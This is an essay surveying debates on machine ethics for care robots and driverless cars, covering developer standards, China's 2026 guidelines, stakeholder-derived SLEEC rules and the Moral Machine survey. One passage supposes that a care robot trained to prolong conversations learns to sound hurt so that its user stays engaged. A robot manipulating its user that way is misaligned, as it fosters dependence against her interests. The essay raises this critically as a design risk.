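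These cases show that safety and ethics differ, which van Wynsberghe and Robbins accept. Fossa points out that it is therefore odd for them to want "safe robots" as the label for everything. However, the makers of the feeding robot could simply give the patient a button that stops it. That would not be enough if her judgement came and went, because someone would then have to decide whether she meant it when she pressed the button.

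Poulsen proposes combining the approaches, with safety always first. His autonomous wheelchair has sensors that stop it before it hits anything. If the user is impatient, it lets her take over the steering, which respects her independence. If she is about to hit something, it locks her out of the controls and drives itself again. A designer could provide all of this with a switch, some sensors and a fixed order of priority, although Poulsen describes letting her steer as an ethical decision by the machine. The example therefore supports careful design more than it supports moral reasoning in wheelchairs. Poulsen also reports a study with 102 participants in which a care robot that adapted to the user's values proved acceptable and usable. That suggests a robot should fit its user, which makers could partly achieve with settings.

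Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also object to the word "moral" because it encourages users to believe that a robot cares about them or has feelings. Makers may profit from that belief, but it leaves the user in a one-sided and deceptive relationship. They cite the robot ethicist Amanda Sharkey, who argues that people who want to build moral machines misappropriate the word "ethical" and should aim to build "safe" machines instead.

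Erica Neely, a philosopher, replies that most ethical theories don't depend on feelings. A machine could follow Kant's ethics, which rests on reason alone, without anyone believing it felt affection for them. But few buyers of care robots will think of ethics this way, and an advertisement for a "moral companion" could easily mislead them. Neely's co-authors disagree with each other about how affectionate a robot should seem. The Andersons object to feigned affection, while Rosas would let care robots mimic human feelings and doesn't consider this deceptive if the robot really follows ethical principles.

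### Keeping responsibility with people

Other critics are less concerned with terminology than with who is responsible for the machine. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that robots should serve people as tools, or, in her deliberately harsh word, "slaves". She reasons that people will own robots and decide what they can do, so people are responsible for them and should intentionally design them not to be moral agents. Because it starts from ownership, her argument applies most directly to the family that buys the robot and the company that builds it. Deborah Johnson and Keith Miller focus on how responsibility is distributed among everyone involved, and argue that designers should keep it "tethered to humans".

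The Andersons accept most of this. They say their machines lack the qualities needed for moral responsibility, and they want the blame for a machine's unethical behaviour to fall on its designers and builders. The remaining disagreement is about whether a rule inside the machine makes the responsible people harder to identify, which also matters for legal liability.

Formosa and Ryan argue that a driverless car may have to act too fast for any human to decide. Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, reply that people choose whether to release such cars at all. A government could ban them, restrict them or require a human supervisor, just as it can choose not to lay landmines even though they exist. This is a good answer to the claim that artificial moral agents are inevitable, but once a government has allowed the cars, someone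 still has to decide how they should brake.

### A robot sold for any home

AlphaGo, Google's program for playing the board game Go, makes moves that its designers can't predict. This isn't a concern because it can only play Go. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins conclude that makers can deal with unpredictable machines by restricting the context in which the machines operate, without building ethics into them.

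Neely doubts that this will work for long, since a truly autonomous machine would face many kinds of situations and have to respond flexibly. Byford expects companies to use systems like AlphaGo for much more than board games, if only to satisfy their shareholders. Winfield agrees with the critics here, although his own group built the consequence engine. He says that every robot is somewhat unpredictable because the world is, so complexity gives no special reason to build moral reasoning into one.

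A care robot is a harder case than AlphaGo because the buyer decides where it goes. A home might have steep stairs and a toddler, or a dog and a man with dementia who mistakes the robot for a burglar. Makers can't inspect every home, and the number of robots is growing. N1's *Kina uvodi obavezne etičke standarde za humanoidne robote* (2026) cites a Chinese official who said that China made more than 40,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026 and might pass 100,000 for the year. The N1 report also describes humanoids entering homes, hospitals and childcare facilities.

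Makers can restrict what a device can do and how it is sold, as well as where it is used. AlphaGo would be harmless in any room because it can only choose where to put a stone. Similarly, a robot that can fetch objects, give reminders and make phone calls, but can't lift people or hand out medicine, could enter most homes without much physical danger. Its maker could also refuse to sell it to people who live alone with severe dementia, or sell it only with a contract for human monitoring.

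Restricting a robot's tasks works less well for social harm, because the same action can be harmless in one home and harmful in another. Calling the daughter after her mother falls is sensible in most families, but in a few the daughter is stealing from her mother, and the call brings her to the house. The maker could let each customer choose whom the robot calls, but the daughter may be the one who sets it up.

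Restrictions also make a general-purpose humanoid harder to sell, because people buy it for the many things it can do and each restriction removes some of them. A maker that restricted the robot enough to predict all its effects might end up with an expensive product that does little more than a telephone.

Rosas wrote in 2019 that the care robots of the time could manage as implicit ethical agents, but he thought this would stop working once machines could learn about any subject and move around freely. Robots that run on large neural networks have moved some way in that direction. Restricting the context they work in is still a good way to reduce physical risk, but it can't replace moral judgement in every home. Built-in rules may not replace it either, because a maker that can't foresee what will happen in a home will also struggle to write rules for it.

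### The proposed moratorium

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins recommend a moratorium on the sale of robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills. This would protect the public while academics continued to study the question. Winfield thinks the proposal is premature, because in 2019 commercial development had not begun, but he is also sceptical about using such machines in the real world. If they ever became practical, he would want a public consultation first, and then closer regulation than for other robots. He therefore disagrees with van Wynsberghe and Robbins much less about policy than about research.

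A ban would also stop people from buying a product they fully understood. Before selling a product, companies normally have to show that it is safe enough and that they have described it honestly, but not that the public needs it. If the main danger is that the word "moral" will mislead customers, a rule against misleading advertising would deal with it more directly. A ban based on makers' claims would also be easy to avoid, since a company could stop mentioning ethics and sell the same software.

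The case for a moratorium is stronger where the customer isn't the user. A daughter who buys a robot for her mother may understand it well, but her mother has to live with it and may not be able to send it back.

### What a developer process contains

When machine ethicists say that built-in ethics will increase public trust, van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask what the public is supposed to trust. If it is the algorithm, the makers have to open it to scrutiny. If it is the designers, they need a code of conduct. If it is the company's development process, buyers need standards and certificates like those for fair-trade goods. Poulsen agrees that researchers in his field need codes, standards and certification, so both sides want some kind of developer process.

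*Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2018) describes how such a process can develop. People first agree on ethical principles. Standards bodies then turn these into detailed guidance, some of which governments may make compulsory. For example, the principle that care robots must be safe underlies ISO 13482, an international safety standard. BS 8611, a British standard published in 2016 and revised in 2023, covers robots of every kind. Winfield and Jirotka call it perhaps the world's first ethical standard for robotics.

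BS 8611 is meant to extend ordinary risk assessment to ethical harm, which includes damage to people's psychological and social well-being. Suppose the woman has had her robot for six months. She talks to it every evening, no longer goes to her Thursday lunch club and cried when it went away for repair. A maker following BS 8611 would have looked for the hazard of emotional dependence before selling her the robot.

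The design team would begin with the causes of dependence. The robot is always available and never bored, and its script might include lines like "You don't love me anymore", which the Andersons criticised in the demonstration video. The team would then ask who is most at risk, probably people who live alone, and estimate how likely and how serious the harm is. Dependence has no unit of measurement, unlike the force of a robot's arm, so the team might count hours of conversation or visits from friends instead. These figures are hard to interpret, because a woman who talks to her robot for three hours might otherwise have talked to nobody.

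Next, the team would reduce the risk. It could delete the lines that express hurt or affection, have the robot suggest phoning a friend, and warn the family about any remaining risk. It would also have to visit users months later to check whether the changes worked. Finally, someone at the company would have to decide that the remaining risk was acceptable and sign the decision.

IEEE 7000, which the engineering association IEEE published in 2021, applies earlier, when the team is still deciding what to build. The team describes how people will use the system and whom it will affect. It then asks those people, or others who can speak for them, what good or harm the system might do, how it might change people's character over time, and what duties it might violate. In this case, the woman might say she wants company in the evenings. Her daughter might worry that she is losing the habit of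 calling her friends. A nurse might object to a machine that pretends to have missed her.

The team groups these answers into values, such as companionship, independence and honesty, and ranks them. It turns the important ones into requirements that engineers can build and test, and records the value behind each requirement. If independence ranks high, one requirement might be that the robot offers to phone a friend whenever the woman has spoken to nobody for two days.

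That requirement would put a rule in the robot, so the developer process and built-in rules can overlap. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would have no reason to oppose it, since a timer and a prompt involve no moral reasoning. They could object if the robot had to judge whether she was lonely enough to need a call.

The procedure also has a weakness that better questions won't fix, which is that the company does the ranking. If the woman pays by subscription, the company earns more when she can't do without the robot.

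### China's guidelines of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, China's science ministry addressed this conflict of interest by issuing ethical guidelines for robot research and development, written by the artificial intelligence ethics subcommittee of a national ethics committee. According to *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发，明确以人为本等 5 项基本原则*, from the technology news site IT之家, the guidelines cover robots that sense, decide and act for themselves in unstructured or changing environments, which would include a care robot in a private kitchen. More autonomous robots may receive a higher risk grade and need more supervision.

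The guidelines start from five principles: human well-being, safety and human oversight, privacy, fairness, and accountability. Some of the detailed clauses tell developers how to work, while others describe what the robot should be like:

| Subject | What developers must do | What the robot must be like |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Describe results accurately and correct misleading statements | Carries a clear mark that it is a robot and doesn't pass for a person |
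| Human control | For highly autonomous robots, define which decisions need human confirmation | People can pause it, stop it or take over |
| Vulnerable users | Carry out a separate risk assessment | Has protective features against over-reliance and manipulation |
| Emotional attachment | Assess the risk of dependence; never optimise for longer use or stronger attachment | Lets the user leave the interaction and end the relationship |
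| Responsibility | Keep the work traceable and agree who is responsible for each part | – |
| Later changes | Reassess the risk after a major update or a change of setting | – |

An implicit ethical agent could meet every requirement in the right-hand column. For example, a robot can carry a label without understanding deception, or have an exit button without understanding loneliness. IT之家 also reports that the guidelines make humans ultimately responsible for design, development and deployment, which is close to what Johnson and Miller want.

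The clause on optimisation applies to developers, but it may affect the robot's behaviour more than any of the requirements for the device. If engineers train a neural network to keep conversations going, it may learn to sound hurt when the woman says goodnight, even though nobody scripted this. Developers might prevent this by choosing a different training goal, but not by deleting sentences from a script. An outside inspector would find the clause difficult to enforce without seeing how the company trained the network.

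Other clauses are hard to apply in a home. Global Times reports that robots must remain under effective human supervision at all times. Read strictly, this would require someone to watch every care robot through the night, although the ministry may only mean that a person can always step in. The duty to reassess the risk after a change of setting should apply when a company moves a robot from hospitals into homes. It probably wouldn't cover large differences between homes, which were the difficulty with restricting the context.

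The guidelines are also weaker than the word "must" suggests. According to N1, they are not a mandatory standard for products, and a separate plan for mandatory rules on humanoids is still at the proposal stage. 刘 (2024), in *《脑机接口研究伦理指引》发布*, described the same subcommittee's guidelines for brain–computer interface research as a reference for researchers.

Ethics review has a firmer legal basis. 科技部's *科技伦理审查办法（试行）* (2023), the science ministry's trial measures on ethics review, requires a review for research that uses people as test subjects. It also requires organisations working on artificial intelligence to set up an ethics committee if their research touches on ethically sensitive areas. A company that tested a companion robot on elderly volunteers would therefore need a review whether or not it followed the new guidelines.

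中評社's *科技倫理審查確保人工智能向善發展* adds that the measures require outside experts to conduct a second review of systems that combine human and machine intelligence and strongly affect people's behaviour or emotions. The article lists dependence on the system among the risks. Its main example is a brain–computer interface, though, so a care robot might not qualify.

### Whether process changes conduct

A developer process can help only if it changes what developers do. In 2018 the software researchers Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested whether a code of ethics does so. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short descriptions of ethical problems at work and asked what they would do. They told some participants to consider the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computing, and found no observable difference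 between their answers and those of a control group.

This result suggests that publishing a code of ethics may not be enough. The code made no difference even though the participants had it in mind and could give the ethical answer without sacrificing anything. But the lack of sacrifice may also explain the result, because many people might choose the ethical answer anyway under those conditions. The experiment didn't test what they would do with a deadline and a manager who wanted the product finished.

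It also tested a code, not a full process. A developer can read that she should avoid harm and soon forget it, but having to fill in a risk assessment, show it to a colleague and sign it makes her think about particular harms and leaves a record that others can check. This gives some reason to expect more from BS 8611 or IEEE 7000 than from a code, but there is little evidence that either standard has changed what robot companies build.

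Winfield and Jirotka strongly favour ethical governance, but in 2018 they found little evidence of good practice to accompany the growing number of ethical principles. They list ten sets of principles for robots and artificial intelligence, counting Asimov's laws, and seven of the ten appeared in 2017. They advise people to be sceptical of a company's ethical claims unless it publishes, among other things, who sits on its ethics board and what the board's job is.

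Most standards are voluntary, though a government can make companies follow one by refusing to buy from those that don't. Safety standards can have more force, because a regulator may refuse a licence to a system that doesn't comply. Winfield and Jirotka's model is aviation, where regulators hold airliners to strict certification and investigators publicly examine what went wrong after a crash. They suggest similar bodies for driverless cars.

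Aviation shows that a process can work very well when outsiders enforce it and failures are obvious. A plane crash triggers an investigation, but a woman who gradually stops seeing her friends does not, and she may say she is very happy with her robot. A regulator could check in an afternoon that the robot has an exit button and a label. To find out whether the robot had made her dependent, someone would have to know what her life was like before it arrived and visit her again a year later.

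## The case for deriving a device's rules from consultation with stakeholders

The woman, her daughter and her nurse know what her life was like before the robot arrived. While engineers are still designing the robot, some researchers would ask such people how it should behave and then write the answers into its software as rules. The robot would have ethical rules, as Formosa and Ryan want, but people would decide the rules and record their reasons, which is much of what the critics want from a developer process.

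*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of how to derive a device's rules from stakeholder consultation. It extends a method that Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022) developed in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* for a robot that helps people get dressed. Both groups call the results SLEEC rules, short for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural.

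The five kinds of rule overlap, and one value can lead to all five. For dignity, Townsend and colleagues suggest that a care robot might address its user as Professor or Rabbi (social), keep her personal information confidential (legal), let her make her own tea if she prefers to (ethical), leave doors open so that she can move about (empathetic) and help her put on religious vestments (cultural). They think the people who design the robot need to feel empathy, though they don't expect the robot itself to feel it.

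### Why consult

Like the Andersons, Townsend and colleagues start from Ross's list of duties, to which they add principles from law, medicine and custom. They let stakeholders, instead of a program, decide which principle matters most in a particular setting. The people to consult include users, carers, advocacy groups, engineers, ethicists, lawyers and community leaders.

One reason to consult widely is that nobody knows everything relevant. An engineer may not realise that carers close the curtains before undressing someone, or a carer that data protection law covers the robot's video. The other reason is legitimacy. Townsend and colleagues argue that consultation makes the resulting rules legitimate even if it doesn't end disagreements or exposes deeper ones. They argue that handing a moral dispute to a machine would only start a new dispute about the machine's authority.

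The argument from knowledge seems stronger than the argument from legitimacy. One remark from a nurse about concussion can improve a rule even if the participants agree on nothing else, while the argument from legitimacy works only if the people affected by the rules were at the meeting.

### The five stages

The team first collects the principles, standards and laws that apply to the device. For a care robot in the European Union, these include UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence, the EU's AI Act and its data protection law. Calinescu and colleagues then describe five stages:

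1. Capabilities: the team lists what the robot can sense and do, with examples that people without technical training can follow.
2. Elicitation: stakeholders turn general principles into rules that refer to those capabilities.
3. Checking: software compares the rules with one another and with the robot's purpose.
4. Implementation: engineers connect each term in the rules to actual sensors and actions, train the robot on examples of obeying and breaking the rules, and add runtime enforcement.
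5. Verification: engineers test a model of the robot's design against the rules, which in their example exposes a robot that responds too slowly to a fall.

A problem at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one.

The third stage is necessary because people with different concerns write rules that don't fit together. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for this stage and uses the dressing robot to illustrate the faults the tool looks for. Two rules conflict if one requires the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request and the other forbids it to open them until 40 minutes after the request. A set of rules can also be too restrictive. If the robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of calling, it can't stay with her for the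 half hour that her carers might want. The tool also looks for redundant rules, which add nothing to the others, and for insufficient sets, which a robot could obey while still doing something the stakeholders wanted to prevent.

The tool can't be used to determine whether a possible behaviour is bad. In one session the participants had to discuss whether patients should be able to disconnect the sensors that monitor their health, a question about patients' freedom that couldn't be settled by a logical check.

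### From autonomy to voice recognition

Ethics enters in the second stage, when the stakeholders choose a proxy for a principle, meaning something more concrete that can stand in for it. They need a proxy because a robot has no sensor for autonomy, so its program could not apply a rule that said "respect the user's autonomy". For autonomy, Townsend and colleagues choose assent, meaning that the user agrees to what the robot is about to do.

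The next step is to find a capability that can detect or deliver the proxy. The dressing robot can detect assent through voice recognition or a touch screen. Calinescu and colleagues call the corresponding capability in their example humanAssents. The robot's program can check at any moment whether it is true or false. The stakeholders can then write a rule that depends on the answer, such as one that stops the robot from calling for help when humanAssents is false.

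Townsend and colleagues treat other principles in the same way. One proxy for privacy is that nobody should see the user undressed, and the matching capabilities include closing the curtains and calling the support team by voice only. Psychological health is a proxy for avoiding harm, and healthcare professionals linked it to the robot's ability to speak, because a voice can reassure. For each capability, the stakeholders discuss what the principle is meant to protect and how the robot might support or undermine it. Hardware can also matter, since an infrared motion sensor raises fewer privacy concerns than one that uses a camera.

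Each step from autonomy to assent to voice recognition loses something, because autonomy means running one's own life, assent is a yes or no at one moment, and voice recognition picks up only the words spoken. A woman who says "fine, call them" because she is tired of being asked has assented without really deciding. It is also unclear how long a yes should last. Calinescu and colleagues list this as an open engineering problem, because people may renew their consent only every few days or weeks, while a robot makes decisions many times a second.

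Townsend and colleagues accept that a set of rules can't capture everything a principle means, and claim only to give practical form to some of its main features. But the chain has the advantage that people can read it. The woman's nurse can object, without knowing how to program, that assent is a poor stand-in for autonomy in someone with a head injury. She would find it much harder to object to a score of −1 in one of the Andersons' tables.

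### The curtains rule

Townsend and colleagues develop one rule in full. It begins with the user's autonomy, so the robot opens the curtains when the user tells it to.

The stakeholders then look for concerns and find that opening the curtains would expose the user to the street if she is undressed. They judge that privacy matters more than autonomy here and add a defeater, so that if she is undressed, the robot keeps the curtains closed and tells her why.

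They also have to check the new version, because a defeater can cause new problems. A refusal might badly upset the user, which Townsend and colleagues rate as a severe harm. They add a second defeater, under which the robot opens the curtains if she is highly distressed. They mention a possible third for night-time, when the robot could safely open the curtains if the lights were off.

The process could continue indefinitely, and Townsend and colleagues don't think anyone could list every exception. They suggest stopping when further work would no longer make the stakeholders more confident in the rule. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), which adopts the same method, the process ends when the team has dealt with every concern raised and the rules no longer change.

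The finished rule is odd, however, because the privacy it protects belongs to the woman who is asking for the curtains to be open, and she would normally be free to give it up. The robot refuses if she asks calmly but obeys if she becomes distressed enough. A human carer would probably point out that she was undressed and ask whether she was sure. The rule is only an illustration in what Townsend and colleagues call a proof of concept, so it is weak evidence of what real users would have chosen. But it does show that a careful process can produce a rule that treats someone strangely, even when there are good reasons for every clause.

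### The language of SLEEC rules

English sentences leave room for misunderstanding. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, note that "tells" has two meanings in the curtains rule: the user tells the robot to do something, and the robot tells her why it won't. Getir Yaman and others at York therefore developed a small formal language for SLEEC rules, close enough to English for lawyers and ethicists to read. A rule has this form:

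`when trigger and condition then response within time`

The trigger is an event, such as a request or an alarm. The condition is optional and depends on measures, which are facts the robot can look up, such as whether the user is undressed. Event names start with a capital letter and measure names with a lowercase one. The response is what the robot must do, optionally within a time limit. The writer can also add "otherwise" and a fallback, such as calling the monitoring centre if the daughter doesn't answer.

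One or more defeaters can follow:

`unless exception then alternative response`

The alternative response is also optional, and a rule without one stops applying when its "unless" condition is true. Feng and colleagues give the example "when DressingRequest then DressingStarted within 10 minutes unless curtainsOpen". When the curtains are open, the robot no longer has to start dressing the user but is still free to, although most people would take the rule to mean that it mustn't.

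A rule containing "unless" can leave open what happens when its exception applies. Troquard and colleagues give the example of Ana, who attends a meeting unless she is in Rome. Listeners tend to assume that she doesn't attend if she is in Rome, but the sentence doesn't rule this out, since she could join remotely. In logical notation, "φ unless ψ" means only that if ψ is false, then φ (¬ψ → φ). Adding "in which case χ" specifies what follows if ψ is true (ψ → χ). To forbid dressing with the curtains open, the writer therefore has to add "then not DressingStarted".

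This is a weakness in a method that relies on people without technical training to approve the rules. A carer could misunderstand the dressing rule and approve a robot that undresses her patient in front of an open window. The checking software can catch the mistake only if somebody has listed that outcome as a concern.

The order of the defeaters also matters, because the last one that applies overrides those before it. In the curtains rule, distress comes last, so the robot opens the curtains for a woman who is both undressed and highly distressed. If the order were reversed, the robot would keep the curtains closed.

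### Three rules for a care robot

Calinescu and colleagues take their main example from the ALMI project (Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction). ALMI prototyped a robot for people who live at home with mild cognitive and physical impairments, using PAL Robotics' TIAGo, a mobile robot with an arm. The robot helps its user cook a simple pasta dish by fetching the ingredients and reminding her of the steps, and it calls for help if there is a fire or if it finds her on the floor.

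Calinescu and colleagues give three sample rules. R1 concerns meals:

`when MealTime then InformUser within 10 minutes unless userOccupied then RemindLater`

When a timer signals that it is time to eat, the robot tells the user within ten minutes. If she is busy with something personal that shouldn't be interrupted, the robot postpones the reminder. The rule doesn't specify for how long, so an engineer could choose ten minutes or three hours. For a user who forgets to eat, that choice could matter more than the rest of the rule.

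R2 concerns fire:

`when SmokeDetectorAlarm then CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes`

The robot calls emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. The rule has no exceptions, so the robot calls even if the user insists that she has only burnt the pasta. That seems right for someone whose judgement may be impaired, since an unnecessary call does much less harm than a fire.

R3 is the rule for the woman on the kitchen floor. Its first part resembles a plain fall alarm:

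`when HumanOnFloor then CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes`

The defeater then brings in her autonomy:

`unless (not humanAssents) then not CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes`

If the robot finds her on the floor, it must make a call within four minutes if she agrees to one, and must not call during those four minutes if she doesn't. After that, R3 neither requires nor forbids a call, so whether the robot ever makes one depends on the rest of its program. Silence also counts as not agreeing. Calinescu and colleagues identify this fault when they check the rules, along with a clash between R2 and R3.

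R3 gives the woman's wishes more weight than the fall alarm did. But unlike the MedEthEx principle, it has no condition about her state of mind, so a clear "no" counts even if she has concussion. The stakeholders could add a defeater for confusion, but the robot would then need a way to detect it.

### Who took part in ALMI

Potential users and their carers at the ACE Alzheimer Center Barcelona, a major Spanish provider of Alzheimer's care, helped define the robot's two jobs. Calinescu and colleagues don't report how many people took part, how the project consulted them, whether they disagreed, or whether anyone at the centre discussed R1, R2 or R3. They credit the choice of proxies to unidentified "stakeholders".

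Feng and colleagues give more detail about the robot's rules. They count 39, written by two people with technical backgrounds and two without, all co-authors of the article. The same is true of the other eight systems they studied. Across all nine systems, the rule writers were an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers. Feng and colleagues kept them separate from the co-authors who built the checking tool, which reduces one source of bias, but none of the rule writers took part as a user or carer.

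According to these accounts, people in Barcelona helped decide what the robot was for, but researchers decided how it should behave. The rules may still be good, since a lawyer and a psychologist can anticipate many problems that a patient might not. This division weakens the argument from legitimacy more, because that argument depends on giving the people who will live with the rules a say in them, regardless of whose views should count most.

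Robertson, Abbas and colleagues (2019), in *Engineering-Based Design Methodology for Embedding Ethics in Autonomous Robots*, recommend involving users more closely. Their example is a camera capsule that a patient swallows so that doctors can examine her gut. Future versions might steer themselves and release drugs. Robertson and colleagues want patients and doctors to join the design team before clinical trials begin, as partners who are experts in their own experience, rather than only being studied as subjects. If ALMI had been developed this way, a daughter in Barcelona might have helped to write R3, and might have told the designers that her father always refuses help at first but accepts it five minutes later.

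### When a rule changes the machine

A rule can refer only to things the robot can detect or do, so writing rules sometimes means redesigning the robot. ALMI's second job originally required the robot to recognise a person on the floor, register a smoke alarm and make a call. Once the researchers considered the user's autonomy, the robot also had to find out whether she agreed to the call. A cheaper robot with a camera and a phone connection, but no way to understand an answer, couldn't follow R3.

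A camera that can detect a fall also films the user and her visitors, and the stakeholders may decide that detecting falls does not justify the filming. The team then has to remove the camera and either find another way to detect falls or give up that function.

A single defeater can create further requirements. The curtains rule has an exception meant to spare the user distress, so the robot has to recognise when she is highly distressed. The dressing robot would do this by analysing her speech and facial expressions. Townsend and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal, might require the robot to tell her that it was using emotion recognition, so they add a rule requiring it to do so.

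Sometimes no combination of rules and capabilities works. Suppose the woman won't have a camera in her home, the engineers can't detect falls reliably without one, and her daughter sees no point in a robot that can't detect falls. Calinescu and colleagues would cancel the project. They would also cancel it if the stakeholders couldn't agree on the rules, or if an extra capability turned out to be impossible or too expensive. They call cancellation "a positive outcome" because it keeps a robot that could violate people's norms off the market and may reveal gaps in regulation or technology.

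They are right that a process which always ends in approval isn't much of a test. But cancellation is a success only if people are better off without the robot. The woman can fall with or without one, and a robot with an imperfect version of R3 might be better than none. Cancelling because of disagreement is especially hard to justify, since a few stubborn participants could then block a device that most users wanted. Townsend and colleagues were more relaxed about disagreement in 2022. They said that a lack of consensus shouldn't count as failure, and that people should agree on a policy for how to proceed when a conflict can't be resolved.

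A company that has spent millions on a robot won't want to accept that abandoning it is a positive outcome, and the five stages don't give the woman or her nurse the power to make the company cancel it. A regulator could give them that power by refusing to approve a robot whose maker hadn't completed the process.

### Time, people and numbers of rules

Feng and colleagues give the best evidence of how much work the method takes. Their nine systems have 233 rules between them, and for each system one or two technical people worked with between one and four non-technical people. Five of the nine show the range:

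| System | Rules | Defeaters | Non-technical people | Technical people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMI care robot | 39 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Dressing robot | 31 | 39 | 4 | 1 |
| Hospital emergency triage system | 26 | 20 | 3 | 1 |
| Driverless car giving way to emergency vehicles | 19 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Forest protection system | 15 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

The number of defeaters, or exceptions to rules, varies much more than the number of rules. The dressing robot has fewer rules than ALMI but almost five times as many defeaters. It also involved the most non-technical people, who may have thought of more exceptions. But the driverless car also has more than one defeater per rule, and only two people wrote its rules. Nine systems are too few to separate the effect of the people from that of the task.

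Developing, collecting and evaluating all nine sets took around 140 hours, or about 36 minutes per rule. The software checked each set in less than a minute. It found 20 conflicts that arise only in particular situations, even though the writers had already met to review their rules by hand. The writers said that using the tool instead of those meetings would have saved them at least ten hours, and that they would have liked to have it while writing. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes a version that lets people write and check rules in the same program, and reports a preliminary study with eight stakeholders.

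Spending 140 hours on nine systems is very little by the standards of robot development. A company would probably need longer, because the writers were colleagues who already understood the method, and many of the systems existed before they started. A company would have to find users and carers, explain the robot to them and arrange meetings that someone with memory problems could follow. Calinescu and colleagues add that people without technical knowledge often ask for things a robot can't do, while engineers often miss the finer points of these requests, so some of the time would go on teaching each group about the other's work. Robertson and colleagues report that limits on time and budget already restrict this kind of participation, and that designers tend to test early prototypes without users, even though changes would be cheapest at that stage.

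## Whether consultation can settle which rules a device should follow

A company with more time and money could consult many more people, but they might still disagree about what the robot should do. Some critics of machine ethics think this problem has no solution, because philosophers haven't settled on an ethical theory and a robot would need different instructions under each of the main ones. If the woman on the kitchen floor doesn't want her daughter called, a robot built to maximise welfare might call anyway, while one built to respect people's choices might not. These critics say engineers have nothing to encode until somebody shows which theory is right.

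In *A Challenge for Machine Ethics* (2009), the philosopher Ryan Tonkens argues that engineers need an ethical theory that they can program and that also permits people to build the machine. He tests this requirement on Kant's ethics, which forbids treating a rational agent merely as a means to someone else's ends. Tonkens argues that this rule would protect a machine capable of following Kant's principles, yet its makers would be creating it for their own purposes. Building the machine would therefore violate Kant's ethics.

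This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to build a machine that reasons from a complete moral theory. It matters much less for a robot with R3, the rule about calling for help after a fall. R3 doesn't come from Kant or any other single theory, and nobody thinks a robot deserves respect because it can check whether humanAssents is true.

Defenders of built-in rules answer the wider objection by pointing out that people who disagree about theory can still agree about what one device should do in one setting. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023), by David Bourget and David Chalmers, provides some evidence for this from a survey of professional philosophers. Support for the three main kinds of theory was almost evenly divided, with 32% favouring theories based on duties, 31% consequences and 37% virtues. But when asked about a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts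 it onto a track where it will kill one, 63% would divert it and only 13% wouldn't.

Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin describe something similar in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). Both had worked with the US commission that recommended rules for research on human subjects in the 1970s. The commissioners usually agreed about which kinds of research were acceptable, but gave different reasons.

These examples show that engineers can have something to encode even when the theory is unsettled. But agreement about one case may not extend to the next. Only 22% of the philosophers were in favour of pushing a man in front of the trolley to save the five. Similarly, the woman, her daughter and her nurse could all agree that the robot should respect a clear refusal, and then disagree about what it should do if she has bumped her head.

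### The Moral Machine and the German commission

The largest attempt to find out how the public wants a device to behave is the Moral Machine, a website about driverless cars. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports that the site collected 39.6 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Each visitor saw 13 dilemmas in which a driverless car's brakes have failed, and it can either stay on course and kill one group of characters or swerve and kill another.

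The researchers varied nine features of the dilemmas, including the number of characters, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they were crossing legally. They estimated how much each feature affected people's choices, averaging over the others. The three strongest preferences were for saving humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The gap for age was 49 percentage points, so people saved the young characters about three times in four.

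They also sorted 130 countries into three clusters by their answers. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Pakistan. The Southern cluster, made up mostly of Latin American countries and places with some French influence, had a weaker preference for humans over pets and a stronger one for women over men. People in countries with weaker legal institutions were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally.

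A year earlier, the German transport ministry had put the same problem to an ethics commission of 14 members. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired it, and its members came from fields including philosophy, law, engineering and the car industry. Its report, *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), contains 20 rules. The ninth forbids any distinction between people by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental constitution when an accident can't be avoided.

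| Choice | Moral Machine, average preference | German commission |
|---|---|---|
| Humans or animals | Save humans | Save humans |
| More people or fewer | Save more | May program cars to reduce injuries in general, but may not trade one victim against another |
| Young or old | Save the young, strongly | No distinction |
| Women or men | Save women, slightly | No distinction |
| Fit or unfit | Save the fit, slightly | No distinction |

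An engineer who followed the survey would have to make the car prefer children to pensioners, which the commission's rules prohibit. Awad and colleagues discuss this conflict and don't think policymakers have to follow public opinion, but they warn that a government that gives children no special protection should be ready to explain why.

The survey is a poor basis for a rule. Its participants were volunteers who found a website, and they were more often young, male and educated than the general population. The dilemmas also assume that the car knows for certain who will die, whereas a real car may have trouble telling a child from a short adult. Finally, participants could not choose to have the car ignore age. *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), by Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray, reports that most participants chose to treat people equally when given that option. This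 suggests that the public may be closer to the German commission's view than the original results indicate.

The philosopher Abby Everett Jaques makes a different criticism in *Why the Moral Machine Is a Monster* (2019). The website's users judge one crash at a time, but a car's software is a policy for every crash. Someone might save a child instead of an old man in a single dilemma and still object to a country where every car is programmed to hit old people. The same person can therefore consistently agree with the survey's respondents about the single crash and with the commission about the policy.

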